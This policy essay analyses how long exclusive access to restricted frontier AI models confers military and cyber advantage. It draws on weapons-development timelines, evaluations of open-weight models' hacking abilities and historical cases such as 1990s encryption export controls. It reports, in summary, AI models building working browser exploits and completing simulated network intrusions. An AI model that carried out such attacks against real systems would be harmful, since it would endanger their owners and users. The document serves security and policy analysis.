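The NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, says Aires Tide, a test vehicle, was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster" to produce than with traditional manufacturing. Those figures combine the effects of AI, supercomputing and 3D printing. A test vehicle is also easier to make than a weapon, which has to last thirty years in storage and work reliably in a war.

The agency's budget suggests that the difficulty lies more in producing weapons than in designing them. For 2027 it requested $499 million for a programme to design and prototype new weapons faster, and $4.9 billion to overhaul the production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. The current goal is 80 pits a year from two sites (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*).

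For conventional weapons, there are more plans than results. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 (Department of War, 2026) predicts that AI will change how the military develops its capabilities. One of its projects, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence data into weapons "in hours, not years", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. That is conceivable for a software change to an existing missile but very hard to believe for a new one. Programme managers seeking funding have reason to overpromise, and *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* finds that American planners tend to overestimate a technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term effects.

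The largest published gain from a frontier model is in using weapons rather than developing them. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an intelligence official who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. These figures are not evidence that a restricted model has designed a weapon that soldiers then received, though classified programmes may have got further.

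### Five million researchers or fifty billion

So far these tools help human designers. Forethought's argument is about AI that replaces them. Its estimate that by 2030 a company could run the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion expert workers assumes that each copy needs no more computation than a human brain and works about five times a person's hours. It also depends on three further assumptions:

- A brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations a second.
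- The company has chips for about 10²³ calculations a second, a figure that the other numbers imply.
- All of those chips run expert workers, and none serve customers or train the next model.

Nobody knows the brain figure to within a factor of a thousand, so the table varies only that assumption. Its last column uses another figure from Forethought, about 20 million full-time research and development workers worldwide.

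| Calculations a second per copy | Copies | Equivalent human workers | Time to match ten years of the world's research |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion | 1.5 days |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 500 million | 5 months |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million | 40 years |

Forethought gives this range, from 5 million to 50 billion workers, in a footnote, but the chart in its main text shows only the estimates in the billions. The report also predicts that one project could put more thought into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. That is easily true if each copy needs 10¹⁵ calculations, because only some of the world's 20 million researchers work on weapons. If a twentieth of them do, the prediction is probably wrong at 10¹⁷ calculations per copy, because the project's 5 million workers would need two years to match a decade of the researchers'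 work.

Even in the most pessimistic row, a decade's work takes two years, which is an enormous lead. The other assumptions are more open to challenge. For instance, AI might need far more computation than a brain to match an expert, or the company might want its chips for paying customers. Extra researchers also duplicate one another's work, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that a hundred times as many researchers would speed up research only about thirtyfold.

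### The claim of decisive new weapons

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the boldest conclusion from such numbers in a 2024 essay. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his prediction that within years any military without superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, would be "hopelessly outclassed". He expects superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, enough to put even nuclear deterrence in doubt.

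According to what Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine", AI that can do AI research turns a small lead in AI into a large one, because the leader improves faster than its rivals. The leader then has its research workforce design weapons, which rivals face before they can counter them. Amadori and colleagues contrast this with a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to do much of today's work faster and more cheaply without giving anyone a weapon that defeats everyone else.

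A government would not have to pay for most of that workforce. Private spending on AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country, according to an OpenAI paper summarised in SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026). The OpenAI paper also argues that economic strength has historically mattered more than particular weapons, which counts against relying on a single invention to win.

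RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, takes the possibility of a decisive weapon seriously but describes it more cautiously. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that very advanced AI might lead to the sudden emergence of a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not retaliate with its own cyberattack. He added that, in the history of military innovation, being able to adopt a technology has mattered more than inventing it first. His choice of a cyberattack as the example seems significant because software needs no factory.

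### How much time faster design saves

A hypothetical missile programme takes ten years: three for concept, design and simulation, one for the prototype, three for testing, two for producing the first batch, and one for training. In this example, a restricted model does the first three years' work in a tenth of the time and changes nothing else.

3 × 0.1 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7.3 years

If a missile programme takes ten years, three of them spent on design, a model that makes design ten times faster saves 2.7 years, or 27%. Even with an infinitely fast model, the missile would still take seven years. A tenfold speedup saves nine tenths of the time design used to take, so the total saving depends more on design's share of the schedule than on the model's speed.

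Some real programmes had even less to gain. The maker of THAAD, an American missile defence system, won the contract in 1992 and began testing in 1995, but the army did not get its first system until 2008. Cutting the three years before testing to a tenth would have shortened the wait from contract to delivery by 17%. The Fire Scout, an unmanned naval helicopter, flew a year after its 2012 contract but spent six more years in development and assessment before it was cleared for operations. Cutting that first year to a tenth would have shortened the total time by 13%.

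Steckler, who uses both cases, also cites RAND figures showing that testing accounts for only 21% of the cost of developing an aircraft and 15% for a guided weapon. Testing is fairly cheap but very slow, and a bigger research budget does not speed it up. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its central testing office by nearly 74%, so faster design may lead to longer waits for testing.

The THAAD case also gives some support to the view that AI could speed up weapons development. THAAD's manufacturer blamed years of failed tests on rushed development and poor quality control. More careful engineering before the first flight could have saved years afterwards, and a large AI workforce might supply it.

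The central disagreement is how much that workforce can make up for a shortage of laboratories and test ranges. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats research as 70% thinking and 30% physical work and equipment, roughly how American research spending divides between labour and everything else. In its formula, multiplying the thinking by a thousand without adding equipment still makes technology advance about 38 times as fast. By contrast, the missile programme in my example gets at most 30% shorter.

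The two results differ because the formula describes technology as a whole, where progress in mathematics or software can make up for a slow year in rocketry. A particular missile still has to pass its own tests, however much progress other fields make.

### Ways to shorten the later stages

Governments can speed up testing and production, however. Before 2022 Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and it can now do so in two weeks. It accepts more failures because the drones are cheap and soldiers can stop using a bad one. In the United States, the maker of LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 and had the drone flying in combat less than a year later, with perhaps fifteen employees.

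Reorganising work can speed up the development of even nuclear weapons. Engineers finished the B61-13, a nuclear gravity bomb, a year early by changing how they proved that it met its requirements, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *2026 Labs Accomplishments* (2026). They fitted the final reviews, the first production unit and the flight and ground tests into eight months. AI could help with that kind of work. According to Scientific American, one project in the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's main AI research programme, aims to speed up the handover from weapon designers to producers.

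Software upgrades avoid most of the production process. One Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for $300 per drone. A 2025 study that Steckler cites found that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, 1,000 upgraded drones would reach as many targets as 5,000 ordinary ones, though the strikes are still not very precise. These results are evidence that software can improve weapons, but anyone can buy such a module, so they don't show what exclusive access would add.

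Automated factories would change the argument most. If robots could mine materials, make parts and assemble more robots, production would no longer depend on the supply of skilled workers, and industry could keep doubling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects very advanced AI to lead to this, but gradually at first, because humans would have to help build the first capable robots. It compares the general-purpose robots of 2025 to an extremely drunk person. Forethought adds that such factories could make weapons with no human workers to notice, which would make it easier to build a private force in secret. There is little public evidence yet of a weapons factory that runs this way.

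Production remains a serious limit, even for simple drones. Chinese drones make up 90% of the American commercial market, and the United States depends on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. Steckler quotes one drone manufacturer as saying that components for drones built in America are "literally 100 times more expensive", because the United States limits the use of Chinese parts in weapons. A model can look for substitutes, but people still have to open mines and build battery plants. Steckler expects that a war with a major power would remove most bureaucratic obstacles but leave many industrial ones.

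Numbers can outweigh quality in such a war. ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a RAND calculation in which 950 cheap drones defeat 300 autonomous jets, although each jet is nine times as effective. The calculation uses an old rule that a force's strength is proportional to its quality times the square of its numbers. The jets score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500. The rule assumes that everyone can shoot at everyone, which real battles seldom allow. But it suggests that a state whose AI designs an aircraft nine times as effective could still lose to a rival that builds slightly more than three times as many.

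### Which weapons would reward exclusive access first

Applying the earlier arithmetic to three invented schedules shows how much the benefit of a tenfold gain in design speed would vary. All times are in months.

| Project | Design | Prototype and testing | Production | Training | Total before | Total after | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New missile | 36 | 48 | 24 | 12 | 120 | 87.6 | 27% |
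| New cheap drone | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 7.6 | 42% |
| Software upgrade for a drone in service | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 72% |

A government with exclusive access would benefit soonest from hacking tools, because they require no factory or trained army and there is already good evidence that restricted models are better at making them.

Software for weapons already in service comes next, including software for navigation, target recognition, resistance to jamming and strike planning. At the speeds in the table, the holder of the restricted model could issue five or six upgrades a year while a rival issued one or two. A frontier model is far too large to run on a small drone, so the restricted model would have to write and test the drone's software from a data centre. The best object-detection models that fit on such devices perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions, according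 to Steckler. Faster upgrades would most help whoever already owns the most weapons, so the Pentagon would gain more than an AI company or a small state with the same model.

The advantage from restricted AI is harder to judge for cheap drones. Testing and training take little time, which makes good design valuable, but a state also needs factories and components, and rivals can copy the drones they capture. LUCAS is itself a copy of an Iranian drone. A state with a mediocre model and a large electronics industry might gain more from AI-designed drones than one with the best model and few factories.

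New aircraft, ships, large missiles and nuclear warheads would arrive last, at least until AI can run much of the industry that makes them. A head start of 30 days, or even a year, would be a small part of the time needed to develop and build them.

Biological weapons do not fit this order well because they need much less industry than missiles, so physical limits would slow their development less. Mitre cautions that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, but he also told senators that advances in related fields are lowering the practical barriers. Most states have renounced biological weapons by treaty, and a government that broke its promise would be unlikely to publish the results, so the public record is a poor guide to what restricted AI could add.

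## How long exclusive access lasts

Early access under the June order lasts at most 30 days, while a new missile can take ten years to reach soldiers. Whether a head start helps depends on the catch-up time, which is how long an outsider takes to develop an equal capability, and the conversion time, which is how long the holder takes to put its access to use.

useful period = catch-up time − conversion time

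Suppose an agency holds a model that nobody else will match for eight months. If it needs one month to work the model into its hacking operations, it has seven months in which to use it alone. If it wants a new weapon, and designing, building and testing one takes thirty months, others will have had an equally capable model for 22 months by the time the first weapon is ready.

Under the formula, the advantage ends once an outsider has equally capable AI. That is about right for hacking, because a defender with the same model can start finding and repairing the same flaws. For weapons, the formula underestimates how long the advantage lasts. A rival that gets the model in month eight and also needs thirty months to build a weapon will finish in month 38, eight months after the leader. That gap will shrink if the rival builds faster, as one with more factories probably would.

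Some gains also outlast the useful period. Stolen documents stay stolen, and a hidden way into a network works until somebody finds it.

A government could plausibly turn access to a model into usable hacking capability in about a month. CISA was reportedly scanning government code with Mythos Preview within weeks of getting full access. The technical work can go much faster. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, on repairs that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model had 48 hours to work out the flaw behind a repair and build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor's computer. It succeeded for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, once in 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although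 the whole project cost over $100,000. A similar effort against Google Chrome failed. An intelligence service would still have to lure its target to the page and avoid detection afterwards.

### If AI speeds up the leader's research

If the leader's AI makes its research four times as fast, starting when the leader is eight months ahead, how long rivals take to catch up depends on when their research speeds up too.

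If everyone speeds up at once, perhaps because the AI tools responsible are on sale, the rivals do eight months' work in two.

If a rival speeds up only when its own AI reaches the level that made the leader faster, it does so in month eight. By then the leader has done 32 months' worth of ordinary research beyond that level. The rival, now equally fast, needs eight months to cover the same ground, so it stays eight months behind, but those eight months now represent four times as much progress as before.

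If the rivals never speed up, the lead grows by three months every month. By month five, the leader has done 20 months' worth of research. A rival that started eight months behind reaches that point in month 28, which is 23 months later.

Faster research also shortens the weapon's conversion time, but it speeds up only the design phase. If design takes 12 of the 30 months and building and testing take the other 18, making design four times faster cuts the total to 21 months.

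| Who speeds up | Catch-up time | Useful period for hacking | Useful period for the weapon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 8 months | 7 months | None |
| Everyone at once | 2 months | 1 month | None |
| The leader, then each rival at the same level | 8 months | 7 months | None |
| The leader alone (capability reached in month five) | 23 months | 22 months | 2 months |

The leader benefits from the weapon only in the last row, where rivals can't copy whatever made the leader faster. Even there, it takes rivals only eight months to match the model the leader had on the first day.

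### How quickly others have caught up

Another leading American company may catch up almost immediately. In April 2026, the month Mythos Preview appeared, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a comparable jump in hacking ability in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Nextgov/FCW reports that developers have regularly introduced models with similar capabilities since then.

Criminals and most governments have to wait for an open-weight model. Researchers can measure that wait fairly well because release dates are public and anyone can test the models.

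In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which the British and American institutes assessed together. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best closed models. On ExploitBench it fully exploited none of the 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, while the best closed models fully exploited 20 on average. On the simulated company network it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

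Those two results suggest different catch-up times. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Attackers would soon have a free tool that sometimes worked against small, weakly defended companies, but not against Chrome. The institutes' overall score for Kimi K3 is rather uncertain because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

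The assessment does not convert the gap into months, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this for earlier models. It finds the closed model that an open one matches and counts the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a closed model four months older on 70 short hacking tasks. On simulated networks, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute therefore estimates a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from February at hacking, but one from December in overall ability. For this model, at least, hacking ability had spread faster than general ability.

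AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By September, Z.ai's next open model, GLM-5.3, largely had. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on the V8 flaws, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai released the model in August and acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used or modified it once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

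Those figures come from Anthropic, which sells closed models and has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open ones. Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 is strong, but they compare it with newer rivals. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks, the firm's best result for any open model but still below the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months.

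The newest result is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it equals Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on a new set of simulated networks. According to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026), Kimi completed the attack on one network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, and each success cost about $42. With so few attempts, the two scores are a tie. The Commerce Department cut off access to Mythos 5 in June and then allowed it only to an approved list. Five months later, anyone could download a model about as good, at least at attacking networks like these.

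The best closed models had improved by then. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest network in every run they completed. That network has stronger security than the earlier ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed to break into it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

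If the catch-up time is four to seven months and conversion takes one month, exclusive access to a hacking model is useful for three to six months. That estimate could be wrong in either direction. It counts from the closed model's release, but companies use their models internally for months before that, so the holder's real lead is longer. It also counts only until the open weights are published, but Moonshot and Z.ai had those weights earlier, so the lead over the Chinese government may be shorter.

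Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that the partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models reached attackers. The defensive value of those months depends on how many of the vulnerabilities had been repaired by then.

### How a lead can end early

Rivals can make the same discovery independently. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in common encryption on their own, so neither company was ever sure that it alone knew. The same thing happens with software flaws. To attack the newest Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 had to combine a published repair with a second, undisclosed flaw. Ament and colleagues reported this second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. An intelligence agency that had been secretly using the same flaw would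 have lost it that day, even though nobody had stolen or leaked anything.

Distillation, training one model on a stronger model's answers, lets a rival skip some of the research. It requires many answers, so it works best on models with millions of customers. Outsiders can copy few answers from a restricted model and none from one that never leaves the company. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor exploit results. That would make sense if American models refused to write exploits, leaving none to train on, but the two institutes did not draw this conclusion. If this explanation is right, the protection was brief, because GLM-5.3 could write such exploits a month later.

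A rival that steals the model's weights would catch up in roughly the time the theft takes. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would fit on a single hard drive. Running it well takes much more equipment, which a state would have and most criminals would have to rent.

Insiders can leak a model without breaking in. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Staff can also take the knowledge of how to build a model. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese firms. Engineers who change jobs also remember much of what they learned, and no security system can prevent that.

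Finally, an outsider may get access to a restricted model through someone else's account. Each trusted partner adds more people with passwords. By June Anthropic had announced about 190 partners for Glasswing. If each independently had a 1% chance of losing control of an account in a year, there would be an 85% chance that at least one did. The 1% is invented, and real partners would differ, but the combined risk from many organisations can be considerable even if each is careful. This does less damage than the theft of the model's weights, since the company can close the account once it notices the breach. The intruder then keeps only the answers already obtained, which could include a working exploit.

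Sharing a model with more partners creates more ways for it to leak, but limiting it to very few gives those partners more power. A company can reduce this tradeoff by letting partners send requests to the model without giving them the weights.

### What makes a lead last

Computing power is the hardest advantage to copy. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and the cost of keeping up with the best models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. The Modern War Institute at West Point counts over 4,000 data centres in America and roughly 400 in China. It thinks the American lead has become less secure since December 2025, when the White House allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. At the time, 18 of the world's 20 largest AI chip clusters mainly used chips of the H200's generation.

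A state could remain the only one able to use a model on a huge scale well after a rival has an equal model, because the number of copies each can run depends on its chips. A rival with the same weights and a tenth of the computers can run a tenth as many copies. That would limit a weapons programme that relied on millions of artificial researchers, but it hardly limits a hacking unit that wants to get into one company, since a successful attack on a test network cost $42.

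Secrecy helps prolong exclusive access because rivals look harder for something they know exists. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it told every other developer that such a model was possible. Agencies that warn about an encryption weakness give codebreakers elsewhere a similar hint, even if they withhold the method.

A model that stays inside the company combines several of these protections. Outsiders can't distil it or test it, and may not know how good it is. Today many employees can still use such models, so some of them could compete with the company's leaders or become whistleblowers. Forethought expects this to change if AI takes over the research, because fewer people would then need access. While they have exclusive access, the leaders could buy more chips, lobby to restrict competitors or even sabotage them. But a company that never sells its best model gives up the revenue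 that would pay for the next one. A government contract could replace that revenue, so officials may have more influence over an internal model than over one with millions of customers.

The largest disagreement is about AI that speeds up AI research. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, asked forecasters whether effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. The survey dates from August 2025, so the forecasters had not seen the past year's models.

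Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that if AI sets off a period of rapid software progress, there is a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten would. If three years of progress fit into one, a rival that began eight months behind and continued at the ordinary pace would end that year 32 months behind.

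Participants in the workshop described in Toner, Beers and colleagues' *When AI Builds AI* disagreed about whether AI will fully automate the research or be just another set of software tools. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes a temporary lead from one that reinforces itself. The open-weight results so far look like temporary leads that the front-runners keep renewing. If the gap widened year after year, that would be evidence of a self-reinforcing lead, but outsiders couldn't see this happening among models that companies never release.

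### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Governments have had secret leads in mathematics before. In 1970 James Ellis at GCHQ showed that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford, who did not know of this work, published the general idea in 1976. A year later, three researchers at MIT developed essentially Cocks's method, which became known as RSA. GCHQ did not make its discovery public until 1997.

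The agency kept its secret for 27 years, but it had sole possession of the practical method for only four, about as long as the American nuclear monopoly lasted. As far as outsiders know, it made little use of the method in that time, partly because computers were too slow. Turning the method into a usable capability took longer than others took to catch up, so the useful period of exclusive access was zero.

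A secret weakness in encryption would be much quicker to use than Ellis and Cocks's method of protecting messages, which helps only after an organisation has equipped its own people with it. An attack needs no cooperation from the other side, and it can work on messages that an agency recorded years ago. Rediscovery should also be faster now, because several companies have AI that can search for such results, whereas few academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s. But it may require a billion dollars' worth of chips, which Diffie and Hellman did not need, and that could slow it down.

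### The encryption export controls of the 1990s

The US government later tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. It classed such software as a munition and generally let companies export only weak versions with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's browser by trying keys on about 120 workstations for eight days.

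Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the program PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. Federal investigators pursued him for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters also printed the source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. By 1999, researchers led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government lifted most of the controls in January 2000.

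Export controls on encryption had some effect while they lasted, since weak encryption remained common for years and the NSA presumably benefited. They also did harm long afterwards. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many websites fall back on the old export-grade keys, which servers still accepted.

Frontier AI is easier to control than the encryption program PGP was, as long as the developer keeps the model's weights private. PGP was small enough to run on a home computer, and a competent programmer abroad could write an equivalent from published papers. A closed model can stay in its data centre, so the company can turn away a foreign customer or close an account. Few foreign companies have the chips to build a substitute.

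The comparison with the 1990s encryption controls fits open-weight models much better. The US government cannot recall Kimi K3.1 Pro, just as it could not recall PGP, and Moonshot does not need its permission because it is not an American exporter. Under the 1990s controls, American companies lost sales to foreign competitors who already had the mathematics, whereas competitors in 2026 still had to build a model equal to Mythos 5, which took them about five months.

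## What exclusive access changes between states

Even a lead too short for building missiles can give one state power over others that depend on its AI service. Moonshot took about five months to publish a model as good as Mythos 5 at attacking test networks, but America's allies lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 within hours of the Commerce Department's letter in June. A short lead can also determine which state breaks into the other's networks first, and a rival that expects to fall too far behind to catch up may consider attacking before that happens.

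### Power over a service that others need

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states gain power by controlling the hubs of networks that everyone uses. A state can cut an opponent off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect"). One of its cases is SWIFT, which banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks because of European sanctions and American pressure.

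In AI, the hub is a handful of companies and the data centres that serve their models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the June letter as closing a chokepoint. The panopticon effect has received less attention. When a foreign ministry asks an American model to summarise its cables, it sends them to a computer that an American company controls, and US surveillance law lets agencies compel communications companies to hand over data about foreigners abroad. There is no public evidence that agencies have collected foreign governments' prompts this way. But Anthropic could detect the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 only because the hackers were using its service.

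A state that cuts others off from its AI loses some of its ability to watch what they do with it. If Anthropic had kept those hackers out, they would probably have run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no American company could have watched them.

### What allies lost in June 2026

Businesses that had built the two models into their work had to stop mid-task, and most had no contractual remedy. Buying through a large cloud platform did not help, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic regardless of platform. The British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Fable had been available for only three days, so few of them can have come to rely on it, and the shock came mostly from learning that access could be cut off.

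Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, accepted that powerful AI might need restrictions but objected to imposing them on allies. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe," he said, according to Bertuzzi's *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026). The timing was awkward because the European Union was about to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supplies of chips and minerals. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the shutdown a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

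G7 leaders met in France that week and discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. According to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), the partners could be countries or companies, and they would use the models partly to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. The leaders promised closer cooperation in a joint statement, but B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) notes that the G7 has no formal powers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the episode as part of a turn towards "ad hoc government control".

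Britain had a second surprise in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. An American official explained the request to Politico by saying "Because they're American companies" (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The stated aim was to secure American systems first. Washington had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

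This second restriction affected what British officials could learn about the models more than whether they could use them. Without the institute's early tests, they would have had to rely on what the US government or the developers told them. Two days after the reported reversal, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership to share information on frontier AI and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They had presumably been negotiating it for some time. Joint testing will help only if the companies give the testers access to their models.

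### Why Europe built Galileo

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later. Other suppliers saw an opportunity. The day after the shutdown, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and stressed that customers could run it on their own hardware. Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* argues that the ban pushed European and Asian customers towards Chinese models. That is plausible, but the advertisements don't show that customers switched.

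Satellite navigation is an older and better-documented case. Until 2000, the US military deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski think the possibility of denial was enough to make Europe fund Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe paid for Galileo even though Washington had never cut off its access to GPS. Washington has already cut off access to AI, and a promise not to do it again would bind the next president only weakly. The AI companies also answer to shareholders and creditors.

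Galileo also shows how slowly a substitute can arrive. European governments committed to the idea around the turn of the century, and the system began offering services in December 2016. The delay was tolerable because an accurate position is worth about the same whichever satellites provide it. A European frontier model would have to keep up with competitors whose costs multiply every year. Matching a fixed level of ability is much easier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a model that needs €1 billion of computing today would need about €125 million in two years. Europe could afford that, but the model would only match what the leaders had two years earlier.

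The European Commission announced a package of measures nine days before the shutdown. It wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and estimates total investment at €422 billion over a decade, but it has not confirmed who will pay. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

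An objection to the whole theory is that chokepoints can be evaded. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined American control over chips, and that "any single point of control will be circumvented". Woodward and Rogoyski agree that controls eventually fail, but argue that they fail slowly and that a country can suffer real harm in the meantime. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, the chokepoint is strongest just after a big advance, when defenders most need the new model. American companies also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to lobby against cut-offs, though this did not prevent the June cut-off.

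### What dependent states can do

Woodward and Rogoyski advise almost every country against trying to train its own frontier models. They recommend that organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They also recommend that organisations store the weights on computers in their own country and have staff practise switching to them. A withdrawal like the one in June would then make the service worse without ending it. They estimate that the necessary computers would cost a small state tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Storing the weights is cheap by comparison, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3.

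Countries that host computers at home still depend on foreigners. About 70% of the national AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. Access to the fallback, Chinese open-weight models, could also depend on American decisions. In July the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on these models, which gives other governments a good reason to download the weights early and not rely on somebody else's cloud.

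They also want governments to negotiate for continued access, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy if access stops. Some countries have something to bargain with. The Netherlands has ASML, which leads the market in machines for making advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC, which dominates the production of those chips. The United Arab Emirates had less leverage and accepted limits on its cooperation with China as one condition of getting American technology. Britain has strong researchers and security agencies, but its best public AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly a diplomatic problem.

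### Who gains, attackers or defenders

The political scientist Rebecca Slayton argued in 2017 that the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace depends on what each side stands to gain and what it costs to build and manage an organisation able to do the work, so it can differ from one pair of opponents to another. She considered it too simple to say, as people often do, that attackers have the advantage because they need only one way in while defenders must guard everything. Her main case was Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. She estimated that it very probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran.

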